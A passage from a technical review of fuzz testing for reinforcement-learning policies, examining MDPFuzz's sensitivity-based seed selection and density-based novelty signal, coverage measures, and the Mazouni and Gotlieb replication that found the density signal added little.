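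A random change may fall in a direction where the reward hardly varies, and this becomes more common as the number of dimensions grows. For the humanoid robot, whose initial state has 47 numbers, the slope in a random direction is on average only about 12% of the steepest slope. Even if the slope around one seed is three times as steep as around another, a single random change for each will rank them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. The fuzzer doesn't repeat the estimate, so a seed whose sensitivity was underestimated stays at a disadvantage.

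Testing several directions per seed would help, but each direction requires a run. Adding a small constant to every sensitivity requires no extra runs and ensures that no seed has a selection probability of zero. CureFuzz already ensures this because its low-reward and novelty terms are exponentials, which are always positive.

### Measurements on robot policies in 2026

Several recent benchmarks measure how much a robot policy's success depends on the initial conditions. In *Retrieve to Act* (2026), the success rate of GR00T N1.7, a policy that follows written instructions using camera images, fell from 82% to 11% as the offset of the robot's starting pose grew from 0.1 to 0.5 radians. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0 in the sensitivity formula, the average drop is about 1.8 per radian. But this slope compares averages over many trials, so it doesn't show which starts are sensitive.

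Averages can also hide how many individual outcomes change. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran an earlier version, GR00T N1.5, on 80 matched pairs of household tasks, with and without a change in lighting. Under the mildest change, successes fell only from 59 to 58, but 13 of the 80 outcomes differed: seven successes became failures and six failures became successes. *LIBERO-MAX* found the same pattern on a larger scale. Changing the camera view midway barely changed one policy's success rate, from 72.5% to 72.6%, although 66 cases turned into failures and 67 into successes. Because the sensitivity formula uses an absolute value, changes in opposite directions don't cancel out as they do when averages are compared.

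A large drop in performance doesn't show its cause either. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) criticizes such benchmarks for mainly measuring how much performance falls. They don't show, for example, whether a two-armed robot chooses a hand based on the object it sees or only on where its arms start.

These results support the premise that small differences at the start can decide an episode's outcome. They don't test whether mutating the most sensitive seeds finds more failures than mutating other seeds.

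### No test of seed selection alone

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of picking seeds by sensitivity. Pang and colleagues removed only the density signal from MDPFuzz, so the reduced version still used both sensitivity and low reward. Mazouni and Gotlieb also kept these two signals together in their replication. He and colleagues examined the contribution of CureFuzz's novelty measure, but not that of the distance between final states. Kang and colleagues compared whole tools.

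The combined results don't show which signal guided the search. For example, Lin and colleagues saw MDPFuzz's tests gather in the low-reward centre of Lunar Lander, but the seeds there may also have been unusually sensitive. The map of rewards alone doesn't show whether low reward or sensitivity drew the search to them.

A direct test would run the same fuzzer twice, once picking seeds by sensitivity and once uniformly at random, with the same rule for keeping mutants. Uniform selection doesn't need runs to estimate sensitivity, so it should be allowed to use those runs to test more mutants. If the fuzzer keeps half of its mutants, uniform selection can test 50% more of them with the same number of runs. Mutants would then have to fail 50% more often under sensitivity-based selection for it to find as many failures, unless the fuzzer also recorded the failures that occur while it estimates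 sensitivity.

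## State coverage measured as probability density

Low reward and sensitivity both depend on the reward, so neither helps much when every passing episode earns the same reward. MDPFuzz has a third signal that doesn't use reward. It keeps a mutant if the policy goes through a sequence of states unlike those in earlier episodes. Pang and colleagues call this freshness and measure it with a probability density, which is lower for newer sequences.

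### What a test can cover

For ordinary software, coverage usually means the share of the code that the tests have run. A neural network runs the same code for almost every input, so its testers have to count something else. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) made this point and introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold for at least one test input. If 450 of a policy's 500 neurons have done so, its neuron coverage is 90%.

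Many alternatives followed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers whose measures count neurons, layers, connections or paths through a network. It also describes measures for policies, by Shi and colleagues, that count states and actions. One of these divides the range of each state variable into intervals. With ten intervals for each of the two-legged walker's 24 variables, there are only 240 intervals to cover, but this ignores how the variables combine. Counting every combination would give 10²⁴ cells, far too many to visit. Shi and colleagues also count combinations of two variables at a time, which gives a manageable 27,600.

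Counts of single states ignore the order in which the states occur. A walker may often lean slightly forward or slightly back, but swinging from one to the other in a single step could be new. Counting transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states, would detect that new swing.

Pang and colleagues chose whole sequences of states, a space they consider too large to divide into cells. They rejected neuron coverage partly because it requires access to the policy's internals, and MDPFuzz treats the policy as a black box. They also objected that it is computed for each input separately, although each state in an episode depends on the one before. This second objection applies less to some newer measures, such as one Guo and colleagues describe, which counts the neurons that stay active for a set time.

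### The cost of comparing sequences directly

Calculating a sequence's probability density is a faster way to tell if it is new than measuring its distance from every stored sequence and taking the smallest. Pang and colleagues timed both methods for a driving policy in CARLA, with 100 states per episode and 17 numbers per state. The distance calculation took 5.3 seconds with 100 stored sequences, 54 seconds with 1,000 and 157 seconds with 3,000, while their density calculation took 0.25 seconds however many there were. At those speeds, checking the roughly 3,500 mutants of a twelve-hour run would take about 15 minutes with the density calculation and 52 hours with distances to 1,000 stored sequences.

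The distance calculation seems slow, though. It took 54 milliseconds per pair of sequences, each containing only 1,700 numbers, and a modern processor can compute a simple distance of that size in microseconds. Better code would probably have made the direct comparison practical for CARLA, although the comparison would still take longer as more sequences were stored.

### From the Markov property to a formula

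The probability density of a sequence says how common it is among earlier ones. By the rules of probability, the density of a sequence $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ is the density of the first state times the density of each later state given everything before it:

$$p(s_0, \ldots, s_T) = p(s_0)\; p(s_1 \mid s_0)\; p(s_2 \mid s_1, s_0) \cdots p(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, \ldots, s_0)$$

Under the Markov property, only the latest state matters for predicting the next one, so each factor shortens to $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$. The definition of conditional density then turns this into a ratio:

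$$p(s_0, \ldots, s_T) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

The right-hand side contains only two unknown functions, the density of a single state and the density of a pair of consecutive states. For the walker, a state contains 24 numbers, a pair contains 48, and a sequence of 300 states contains 7,200. A density over 48 numbers is much easier to estimate than one over 7,200.

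A small example with probabilities shows how the formula works. Suppose a walker is either level (L) or tilted (T), and earlier episodes give these shares:

- 80% of states are L and 20% are T.
- 70% of consecutive pairs are LL, and LT, TL and TT make up 10% each.

The sequence LLLL then has a probability of 0.8 × (0.7/0.8)³ = 0.54. The probability of LLTT is 0.8 × (0.7/0.8) × (0.1/0.8) × (0.1/0.2) = 0.044. The probability of LTLT, in which the walker wobbles at every step, is 0.8 × (0.1/0.8) × (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.8) = 0.006. LTLT has as many tilted states as LLTT, but their order makes it seven times rarer.

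However, each term in the formula involves at most two states, so an episode that combines common transitions in a new way has a high density and the fuzzer treats it as familiar. The recorded data may also lack the Markov property. In CARLA, the density calculation uses only 17 numbers per step, and their next values may well depend on other cars that those numbers don't describe.

### Gaussian mixture models

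MDPFuzz estimates each of the two densities with a Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions, or bell curves:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Each of the $K$ components has a weight $\phi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which describes how far the component spreads in each direction. The weights add up to 1.

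Suppose a state is a single number whose density is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred at 0 with a weight of 0.6 and one centred at 5 with a weight of 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density is 0.24 at 0 and 0.16 at 5, but only 0.018 at 2.5, midway between them, and 0.0000006 at 10. A single bell curve fitted to the same data would peak at 2 and so would not show the low density between the two centres.

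Pang and colleagues justify the choice by noting that mixture models can approximate any smooth density. This requires enough components, however, and they fixed the number at ten in their experiments as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. For pairs of walker states, even ten components have about 12,000 parameters. The data for estimating them come from episodes in which each state closely resembles the one before, so 300 states contain much less information than 300 independent observations would.

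### Updating the models during the search

The usual way to fit a mixture model is expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating how much each component contributes to each data point and adjusting the components to fit the points assigned to them. Every new sequence would require repeating this over all the earlier data, so Pang and colleagues use an incremental version called DynEM.

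DynEM stores three running averages for each component, from which it can recover the weight, centre and covariance. For a new data point $x$, let $w_k$ be the share of the density at $x$ that comes from component $k$. The updates are

$$A_k \leftarrow (1-\gamma)A_k + \gamma w_k$$
$$B_k \leftarrow (1-\gamma)B_k + \gamma w_k x$$
$$C_k \leftarrow (1-\gamma)C_k + \gamma w_k x x^{\mathsf T}$$

and the new parameters are $\phi_k = A_k$, $\mu_k = B_k/A_k$ and $\Sigma_k = C_k/A_k - \mu_k\mu_k^{\mathsf T}$. The update weight $\gamma$ is 0.01. With one component centred at 0 with a variance of 1, a new point at 5 moves the centre to 0.05 and raises the variance to about 1.24. The density at 5 becomes 12 times as high, so the next point there looks less unusual.

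The pseudo-code in an earlier version of the paper by Pang and colleagues sets $w_k$ to component $k$'s density at $x$, without dividing by the total over all components. Taken literally, this would give almost no weight to states far from every component, which are the states most important for the update to include.

A fixed $\gamma$ also makes old data lose influence. The algorithm makes one update for every state, and each update multiplies the influence of earlier points by 0.99. A new sequence of 100 states therefore cuts the influence of everything before it to 37%, and ten such sequences cut it to 0.004%, so behaviour from early in the search can count as new again. Pang and colleagues state that DynEM gives the same result as expectation-maximization in the long run, but such guarantees normally require $\gamma$ to shrink as data accumulate.

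In practice, the fading was probably slower. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the published code updates the single-state model with only the first state of each sequence, and the pair model with 10% of the states. But this also means that the two densities in each ratio come from different data, and the single-state model may fit states late in an episode very badly.

### How MDPFuzz combines its three signals

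MDPFuzz calculates the density of the new sequence after each run in the fuzzing loop. If the density is below a threshold $\tau$, the fuzzer updates both mixture models. A mutant that passes stays in the pool if its density is below $\tau$ or its reward is lower than the seed's. Its sensitivity then determines how often the fuzzer picks it.

Pang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.01. In their illustration, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer keeps the mutant and updates the models. The density of that sequence then rises to 0.048. Similar sequences found later will also have a density of about 0.048, and the fuzzer will discard them unless they earn a lower reward. If the seed earned 200 points, the decisions look like this:

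| Mutant's reward | Density | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 0.300 | Keep, because of the lower reward |
| 220 | 0.008 | Keep, because the sequence is new |
| 220 | 0.048 | Discard |

The second row shows how density could help a search continue where the low-reward rule would stop it. In the climbing task where the robot jumps onto steps higher than 12 cm, that rule discards a 15 cm step because the robot earns more reward on it than on a 12 cm step. But jumping takes the robot through states that stepping never produces, so a search that keeps mutants for their novelty could store the 15 cm step and mutate it further, towards the height at which the robot falls.

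### Products of hundreds of ratios

The illustration uses convenient numbers, but the calculation for a real sequence multiplies hundreds of ratios, so small differences compound. Over 300 steps, ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 10¹², while ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁴. If the first state has a density of 1, the result is between 0.01 and 1 only if the average ratio is between 0.985 and 1. The change from 0.008 to 0.048 would correspond to an average increase of 0.6% per ratio.

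Mazouni and Gotlieb saw this in their own version of MDPFuzz, where most of the values were close to zero or infinity. Changing $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made no important difference to the number of failures found. This is expected from the calculation, since raising $\tau$ a hundredfold moves the threshold for the average ratio only from 0.985 to 1.

Values near infinity are possible because a density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. If the next state is predictable to within a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 24 independent dimensions, the density of the most likely next state is about 3 × 10¹⁴. Multiplying 300 such densities gives a number with more than 4,000 digits, while the largest number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can represent is about 10³⁰⁸.

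Densities also depend on units. Recording one position in centimetres instead of metres divides the density of the next state by 100 at every step, or by about 10⁶⁰⁰ over 300 steps, though the behaviour is identical. A threshold of 0.01 therefore has no fixed meaning across tasks. Its meaning also changes with episode length. A sequence of 100 steps counts as new only if its average ratio is below 0.955, compared with 0.985 for 300 steps. Lengthening the sequences during a search, an option that Pang and colleagues present as an advantage, would therefore change the standard for novelty.

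If nearly all values are close to zero, the fuzzer keeps every mutant that passes, so the low-reward rule has no effect either. If nearly all are close to infinity, only the low-reward rule determines which passing mutants the fuzzer keeps.

The original code reduces the problem by replacing any ratio above 1 with 1. Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that this treats densities as if they were probabilities. The cap prevents familiar transitions from hiding a rare one. For example, if one ratio is 0.001 and the other 299 are 1.1, the capped product is 0.001 and the sequence counts as new. Without the cap, the product is about 2 billion and the sequence counts as familiar. But the cap can also make ordinary sequences look new. If the ratios alternate between 1.2 and 0.9, the cap lowers the product from about 100,000 to about 0.0000001.

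A simpler remedy would be to add the logarithms of the ratios and divide by the number of steps. This avoids overflow and puts sequences of different lengths on the same scale. The tester would still have to standardise the units and choose a threshold for each task, such as the value that 5% of random episodes fall below.

### The link between new behaviour and failures

Measuring novelty accurately helps only if unfamiliar episodes lead to failures more often than familiar ones. Guo and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind coverage-guided testing in general. One reason to believe it is that a policy learns mostly from situations it meets in training, so it may handle rare ones badly. But MDPFuzz compares an episode with those the tester has already run, not with the training data, so a parking manoeuvre can count as new even if the policy practised it many times in training.

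Neuron coverage is the most thoroughly studied test of the assumption, and the evidence is mostly negative. An early result in *DeepXplore* was encouraging, because searching for higher neuron coverage made the generated inputs more diverse. But the full test set for one of its tasks already reached 100% coverage, so neuron coverage could not distinguish that set from a more thorough one. This saturation could be worse for policies, because a single 300-step episode gives the network 300 inputs.

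Guo and colleagues summarise several later experiments. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests largely to testers deliberately searching for inputs that fool the network. Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size with different shares of such adversarial inputs. Neuron coverage didn't rise with the share of errors, but surprise coverage did. Surprise coverage measures how far a network's internal activity departs from its activity on the training data. This result fits the idea that novelty relative to training matters, but it comes from classifiers, and a tester who treats the policy as a black box can't compute surprise coverage.

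There is less evidence on policies. He and colleagues cite a study by Trujillo and colleagues of two networks trained on Mountain Car, in which high neuron coverage was unrelated to high reward. Guo and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues found a negative correlation between reward and coverage of states and actions. This result gives some support to coverage guidance, but a low reward isn't the same as a failure. Low-reward tests may also have higher coverage because a policy that gets into trouble passes through unusual states.

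Pang and colleagues recorded which neurons were active in their five policies and projected the patterns onto two dimensions. States from failing episodes clustered clearly apart from states from normal episodes, while states from randomly mutated starts mostly mixed with the normal ones. A detector based on these patterns distinguished failing from normal behaviour with an AUC between 0.78 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that MDPFuzz reaches unusual parts of a policy's internal logic more efficiently than random mutation.

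The comparison doesn't support that conclusion very well because it is between failing episodes found by MDPFuzz and randomly mutated episodes that mostly passed. Failures found by random testing might look just as unusual. Testing the assumption behind the density signal would require comparing how often mutants of low-density and high-density passing episodes fail.

### Whether density measures coverage

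The density gives no special weight to the numbers that matter for a collision, such as the distance to the next car, so a sequence can count as new for reasons unrelated to danger.

Such a measure may not qualify as coverage. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that a coverage measure must never fall when a tester adds tests, must not depend on their order and must have an upper limit. They criticize NLC, a measure based on the variance of neuron outputs. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the final score depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the extreme tests come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues,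 the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

MDPFuzz has similar weaknesses. Whether a sequence counts as new depends on which sequences came before it, and in what order, because the fuzzer updates its models only when a sequence has low density, and older data gradually lose weight. The density also describes only one sequence at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the policy's behaviour remains untested or when to stop testing.

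Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still be useful for guiding a test generator. The same is true of density, because a search needs only a rough idea of which mutant is more novel. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly proposes a "pseudo-coverage" for policies, where more is better, without claiming to measure actual coverage.

### When the calculation is affordable

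The time needed to calculate a sequence's density grows with the length of the episode and the size of the state, but not with the number of stored sequences. Mazouni and Gotlieb note that a sequence of $M$ states requires $1 + 2M$ density calculations, so a 300-step walk requires 601, each with ten components.

Whether this is a lot depends on the simulator. Pang and colleagues ran two of their simpler tasks both in real time and at the simulator's full speed. In the aircraft task, MDPFuzz's own calculations took 0.24 hours of the twelve in real time and 9.15 hours at full speed. In Coop Navi, they took 1.2 and 9.87 hours. A tester would normally use full speed. At that speed, if choosing random starts takes almost no time, guided testing has to produce more than four times as many failures per test as random testing in the aircraft task, and more than five times as many in Coop Navi, to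 find the same number of failures in twelve hours.

In Mazouni and Gotlieb's experiments, the density calculations took longer than policy execution for every task except CARLA. The signal therefore adds the least time relative to simulation when simulation is slow, which is also when testers most need to save runs.

### The original evaluation

Pang and colleagues tested five policies for twelve hours each and repeated every test three times. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation of the failures in brackets.

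| Policy | Steps per episode | Mutants run | Failures | Failures per mutant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,477 | 161.7 (10.4) | 4.7% |
| CARLA, imitation of expert driving | 200 | 3,167 | 88.0 (7.0) | 2.8% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 100 | 161,543 | 135.7 (12.7) | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi | 100 | 531,200 | 80.7 (4.9) | 0.02% |
| Two-legged walker | 300 | 6,602 | 124.0 (10.0) | 1.9% |

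There was no random baseline, but the two hours of sampling allow a rough comparison. For the first CARLA policy, only one sampled start led to a collision. If sampling was about as fast as fuzzing, it covered roughly 600 starts, so less than 0.2% of them failed, compared with 4.7% of the mutants. One failure is too few for a reliable rate, but the gap suggests that the tool as a whole helped on this policy. It doesn't show which signal was responsible.

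Pang and colleagues also ran MDPFuzz without density, starting from the same seeds. The full version found more failures on all five policies. The aircraft task was the only one where the version without density kept up for the first four hours. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggest that this was because many collisions in that task come from starts in which the two planes will meet unless one turns, and the search can find these without density.

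In plots of the fitted mixture models for the first CARLA policy, the sequences from the full version covered a larger area. This shows that the signal worked as designed, but a search that keeps sequences because they are unusual should produce a wider spread whether or not it finds more failures.

The comparison of failure counts is more direct evidence, but the graph shows only the median run of each version, so it's unclear how much the results without density varied. Removing density also removes more than information about novelty. Because the fuzzer keeps a mutant if either condition holds, the reduced version has a smaller, less varied pool. Keeping some of the rejected mutants at random might have stopped it from running out of seeds in the aircraft task just as well. A control that kept as many mutants as the full version, but chose the extra ones at random, would separate the two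 effects.

Pang and colleagues also used the failures to improve the aircraft policy. They labelled the dangerous frames by hand with actions that avoid a collision, then trained the policy further on these frames and on randomly sampled episodes. A new twelve-hour test found 29 failures, down from 139, and the average reward on 3,000 normal starts was almost unchanged. The failures were clearly useful for repair, regardless of how the search found them. The benefit of guiding the search by density is much less certain, since Mazouni and Gotlieb could not reproduce it on most tasks.

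## The replication that removed the density signal

Mazouni and Gotlieb, with Helge Spieker and Mathieu Acher, chose MDPFuzz for what they believe was the first replication study in policy testing. Several testers had already built tools on it or used it as a baseline, as Mazouni and Gotlieb had in their own work on finding varied failures. But they had found serious bugs in the published code, and they doubted that calculating a density for every episode was worth the computing time. They presented the results in September 2024 at ISSTA, the software-testing conference where Pang and colleagues had introduced MDPFuzz two years earlier.

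They began by rerunning the original code, both with and without its bugs. They then wrote the tool again from the published algorithm and compared three methods:

| Method | How it picks a seed | When it keeps a passing mutant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDPFuzz | By sensitivity | If the reward is lower than the parent's, or the density is below the threshold |
| MDPFuzz without density | By sensitivity | If the reward is lower than the parent's |
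| Random testing | No seeds | No mutants |

The two fuzzers differ only in the density condition, so comparing them shows what density adds to the other two signals. Random testing lacks mutation, the low-reward rule and selection by sensitivity, so a comparison with it can't show which of the three makes a difference.

### What the original code did differently

Pang and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the cap of 1 on the density ratios or the partial updates of the mixture models. When Mazouni and Gotlieb emailed to ask about the updates, Pang and colleagues replied that using fewer states was a good compromise between speed and accuracy, because the models only have to approximate how states are correlated.

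The settings in the code didn't match the paper either. The number of mixture components ranged from one to ten depending on the task, the density threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.1, and the update weight was always 0.1, ten times the value in an early version of the paper. Pang and colleagues confirmed that they had used the values in the paper and said they had changed the code afterwards for testing and debugging.

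Other differences were plain errors. In Coop Navi, the seed pool filled with final states because the code stored a reference to each initial state instead of a copy, and the simulator changed that object as the episode ran. Episodes that start from a final state are usually very short. The sensitivity estimates for the sampled seeds in this task also didn't use the changed initial states.

In the two-legged walker task, someone had disabled the lines of code that ensure a mutated terrain differs from its parent, so about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

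The original evaluation depends on a version without density, but that version was missing for every task except the walker. The walker version still calculated the densities and then ignored them, so removing the signal saved no time. Pang and colleagues suggested producing the missing versions in the same way, by changing only the condition for keeping mutants. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used versions made this way.

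If they are right, both versions in the original evaluation ran at about the same speed, so the comparison didn't show the time that density takes. But this wouldn't explain the whole disagreement, because the original evaluation still found many more failures with density than without it at equal speed. The two studies also disagree about whether density leads to better tests.

### Rerunning the original code

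For the rerun, Mazouni and Gotlieb restored the settings from the paper, fixed the three errors and wrote a version that skips the density calculations. They kept the partial updates and the cap on the ratios. Each fuzzer sampled initial states for two hours and then ran for twelve, and they repeated this three times. For the driving simulator CARLA, where episodes are slow, they doubled both periods.

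The version without density found more failures than the full version in three of the four tasks: aircraft collision avoidance, Coop Navi and the walker. In CARLA, the full version found more, as it had in the original evaluation. Preventing the empty mutations made no difference to the walker results.

The errors in Coop Navi mattered much more. The full version did better, as Pang and colleagues had reported, until Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed both errors. After that, the other version did better, and the fuzzers ran less than half as many tests because they no longer started from final states. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the errors were already in the code when Pang and colleagues evaluated it. The roughly 81 failures that the original paper reports for this task therefore came largely from a different kind of test than the one it describes.

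The rerun also didn't reproduce the dead end that Pang and colleagues saw in the aircraft task. This time the version without density was ahead throughout.

The version without density owed much of its lead to speed. Outside CARLA, it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in twelve. To compensate, density would have had to more than double the number of failures per test. Mazouni and Gotlieb go too far when they take the faster version's lead from the start of fuzzing as evidence that density doesn't guide the search towards failures. A fuzzer that runs twice as many tests per hour will be ahead from the start even if its tests are no better. For these three tasks, the rerun shows that density wasn't worth its computing time, but not that it led to worse tests.

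The best result for density in the study came from CARLA. There, the version without density ran as many tests in 16 hours as the full version ran in 24. The full version therefore ran about two-thirds as many tests over the 24 hours but still found more failures, so its failure rate per test must have been more than 1.5 times as high.

It is surprising that density slowed the fuzzer this much in CARLA, since all of MDPFuzz's own calculations took only about half an hour of the original twelve. This may be partly because the full version keeps more mutants, and each kept mutant needs an extra run to estimate its sensitivity. Suppose nearly all mutants pass, and the full version keeps every passing mutant while the version without density keeps half. The full version then needs about two runs per mutant and the other about 1.5. If the test count excludes these extra runs, they alone would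 raise the time from 16 hours to about 21.

### Seven tasks with 5,000 tests each

In the second part of the study, Mazouni and Gotlieb followed the published algorithm exactly, without the cap and with every state used for the updates. They added three tasks to the original four. Two of the new tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, are standard control problems. In the third, Taxi, a policy drives on an 18 by 13 grid to pick up passengers and take them to their destinations. It fails if it hits something or takes an invalid action, such as trying to drop off a passenger when the taxi is empty.

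Each method had 5,000 tests, and the fuzzers used part of theirs to sample 1,000 initial states for the seed pool. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated each experiment with five random seeds, or three for CARLA.

| Task | Original code after fixes, limited by time | New code, limited to 5,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | More failures without density | 175% more without density |
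| CARLA | More failures with density | 33% more without density |
| Coop Navi | More failures without density | Little difference |
| Two-legged walker | More failures without density | Little difference |
| Cart Pole | Not run | Little difference |
| Lunar Lander | Not run | Little difference |
| Taxi | Not run | Little difference |

The version without density found at least as many failures on every task. Speed can't explain this, because all methods ran the same number of tests. Using density also more than doubled the fuzzer's total running time on every task except CARLA.

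The evidence that density didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it hurt. In the aircraft task, the version without density found 2.75 times as many failures, but its results varied widely between runs. In CARLA, each method had only three runs, so a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if every run of one method beat every run of the other. Mazouni and Gotlieb report medians and interquartile ranges but no significance tests.

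But the density condition, which can only add seeds to the pool, could plausibly do harm. Suppose the low-reward rule has kept 1,000 mutants and the density condition adds another 1,000 that received more reward than their parents. If both groups are equally sensitive on average, the second group gets half of the tests that would have gone to the first. This is a loss if low reward leads towards failures and novelty doesn't. The aircraft task may well be such a case, because Pang and colleagues had suggested that the search can find many of its collisions without density.

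The two CARLA results are hard to reconcile. The full version found over 1.5 times as many failures per test as the version without density in the rerun, but only three-quarters as many in the new code. Chance may be the main reason, since each comparison had only three runs per method, and Kang and colleagues later saw MDPFuzz's failure counts in CARLA vary widely between runs. The code could also matter, because the rerun kept the cap and the partial updates, which the new code dropped. The undocumented version of the signal might therefore work better in CARLA than the published one. Running the new code with and without the cap and partial updates would have shown whether they matter, but the study didn't do this.

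### The comparison with random testing

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on all seven tasks except Lunar Lander. This was the first direct comparison between MDPFuzz and random testing on most of these tasks, and it supports mutating stored initial states. Since the version without density did at least as well as the full one, the advantage over random testing must come from some combination of mutation, low reward and sensitivity.

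Cart Pole hints at which of these matters. If Mazouni and Gotlieb used the standard reward, every passing run would receive the same reward, so the low-reward rule could never keep a passing mutant. In the version without density, the pool would then stay as it was after sampling, and sensitivity would be the only signal left.

Mutation alone can't explain the advantage either. If the fuzzer picked seeds uniformly from 1,000 random starts and changed them slightly, the mutants would be spread almost like fresh random starts and would fail about as often. But sensitivity is zero for any passing seed whose changed episode also passes. The fuzzer would therefore pick only seeds that failed or have a failure right next to them, and their mutants should fail often. This is only indirect evidence that sensitivity helps find more failures on Cart Pole, because none of the three methods uses sensitivity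 without the low-reward rule.

Lin and colleagues later got the opposite result on Cart Pole, but they measured how many tests it took to find the first failure, and they filled the pool with passing starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted all failures. The algorithm they followed puts every sampled start into the pool, including those that fail, so the fuzzer starts with known failures to mutate. A fuzzer that is slow to find its first failure can still find many more once it has one.

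A method can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. Mazouni and Gotlieb projected the failures from all three methods onto two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar points close together. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures from random testing were widely spread, while those from the fuzzers formed a few clusters. In the aircraft task, each method found partly different failures. In the other four tasks, the failures from the three methods were spread similarly. Distances on such a map can be misleading, especially for CARLA, where each initial state consists of 406 numbers, and the study has no numerical measure of variety. It could therefore have missed a benefit of density that affected the kinds of failure rather than their number.

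### Other settings for the density models

A poor choice of settings could also explain why density didn't help, and the original evaluation hadn't compared different ones. Mazouni and Gotlieb had found that changing the threshold made little difference, so they kept it at 0.01 and tried 20 combinations of the other two settings: 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 mixture components, with four update weights between 0.015 and 0.2. (The value of 0.015 may be a misprint for 0.15, since the others are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.)

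No combination was best in every task, and most differences were small. Lower values sometimes did slightly better. The best results came from a weight of 0.05, with 8 components in the aircraft task and 6 in CARLA and Coop Navi.

This makes it unlikely that the original settings were just an unlucky choice, but the search only tried update weights above the original 0.01. With a weight of 0.05, one episode of 100 states reduces the influence of everything before it to 0.6%, so the models describe little more than the latest episode they were updated with. A signal meant to recognise behaviour from hours earlier needs a much lower weight, such as 0.0001, which would preserve about 99% of the earlier influence after the same episode. The slight advantage of lower weights also supports using a lower weight.

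The search also couldn't fix the scale of the densities. The study therefore gives good reason to reject the density signal as Pang and colleagues published it, but it doesn't test a version that uses averaged logarithms and a separate threshold for each task.

### The tie on Lunar Lander

On Lunar Lander, the two fuzzers and random testing found about the same number of failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb thought this might be because the failures were spread evenly over the initial states. If so, no area would be worth searching more than another, and the fuzzers would have little advantage over random testing.

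They could check this because each start consisted of only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical push on the craft, each between −1,000 and 1,000. They ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starts, about one for every unit of force in each direction. The policy failed from about 0.5% of them, the lowest failure rate of the seven tasks.

The failures were denser in some areas of the map, particularly the lower right corner. A search guided by a useful signal should have gone there. Mazouni and Gotlieb see this as a limit of searching by mutation, but they didn't investigate it further.

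The size of the mutations may be part of the problem. The paper describes them only as small. If a mutation shifts each force by at most 10, a seed in the middle of the map needs a chain of at least 90 mutations to reach a push of 900, and the fuzzer has to keep each one. With about 4,000 tests divided among 1,000 seeds, a chain that long is very unlikely unless the signals lead the fuzzer to select the same few seeds repeatedly.

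However, the fuzzers didn't have to start from the centre. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 sampled starts include about five failures, which go into the pool as seeds. Those five get only about 0.5% of the tests unless their sensitivity is well above average. In Lunar Lander, the reward also varies among safe landings, so many harmless seeds could be just as sensitive. The low-reward rule may have made this worse by drawing the search to the centre, as it seems to have done with the policy that Lin and colleagues mapped.

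The tie is also inexact. Random testing finds about 25 failures in 5,000 tests at this rate, and that number varies by about 5 in either direction by chance. With five runs of each method, the fuzzers could have been up to a third better or worse than random testing without the medians clearly showing it. The comparison rules out an advantage as large as one would expect from the map, but a modest advantage is still possible.

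### How others received the result

Pang and colleagues answered the emails from Mazouni and Gotlieb, but they don't appear to have published a reply. The archived release of their code, *Qi-Pang/MDPFuzz* (2022), is version 0.0.1 from April 2022, more than two years before the replication. The archive contains no later version with corrections.

Later papers describe the replication in conflicting ways. Kang and colleagues cite it as showing that simpler rules often find more failures than density, and therefore use an updated version of MDPFuzz. Lin and colleagues cite it as confirming that the density strategy is effective but slow. The replication did confirm that the strategy is slow, but its main finding contradicts the claim that it is effective.

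Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend the version without density because it is simple and needs little computing time. They say more research is needed before extending their conclusion to coverage in general. SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz, two newer tools based on MDPFuzz, had already dropped its density model but kept the idea of novelty. CureFuzz, for example, scores novelty by how badly a neural network predicts the output of another network for the states in an episode.

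## Other measures of novelty and diversity

The replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb is evidence against measuring novelty by the density of state sequences, but there are other measures. CureFuzz uses a neural network's prediction error, SeqDivFuzz uses a learned similarity measure, and G-Model uses the state in which an episode ends. Quality-diversity testing uses a few hand-picked features of the policy's behaviour.

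### Novelty as prediction error

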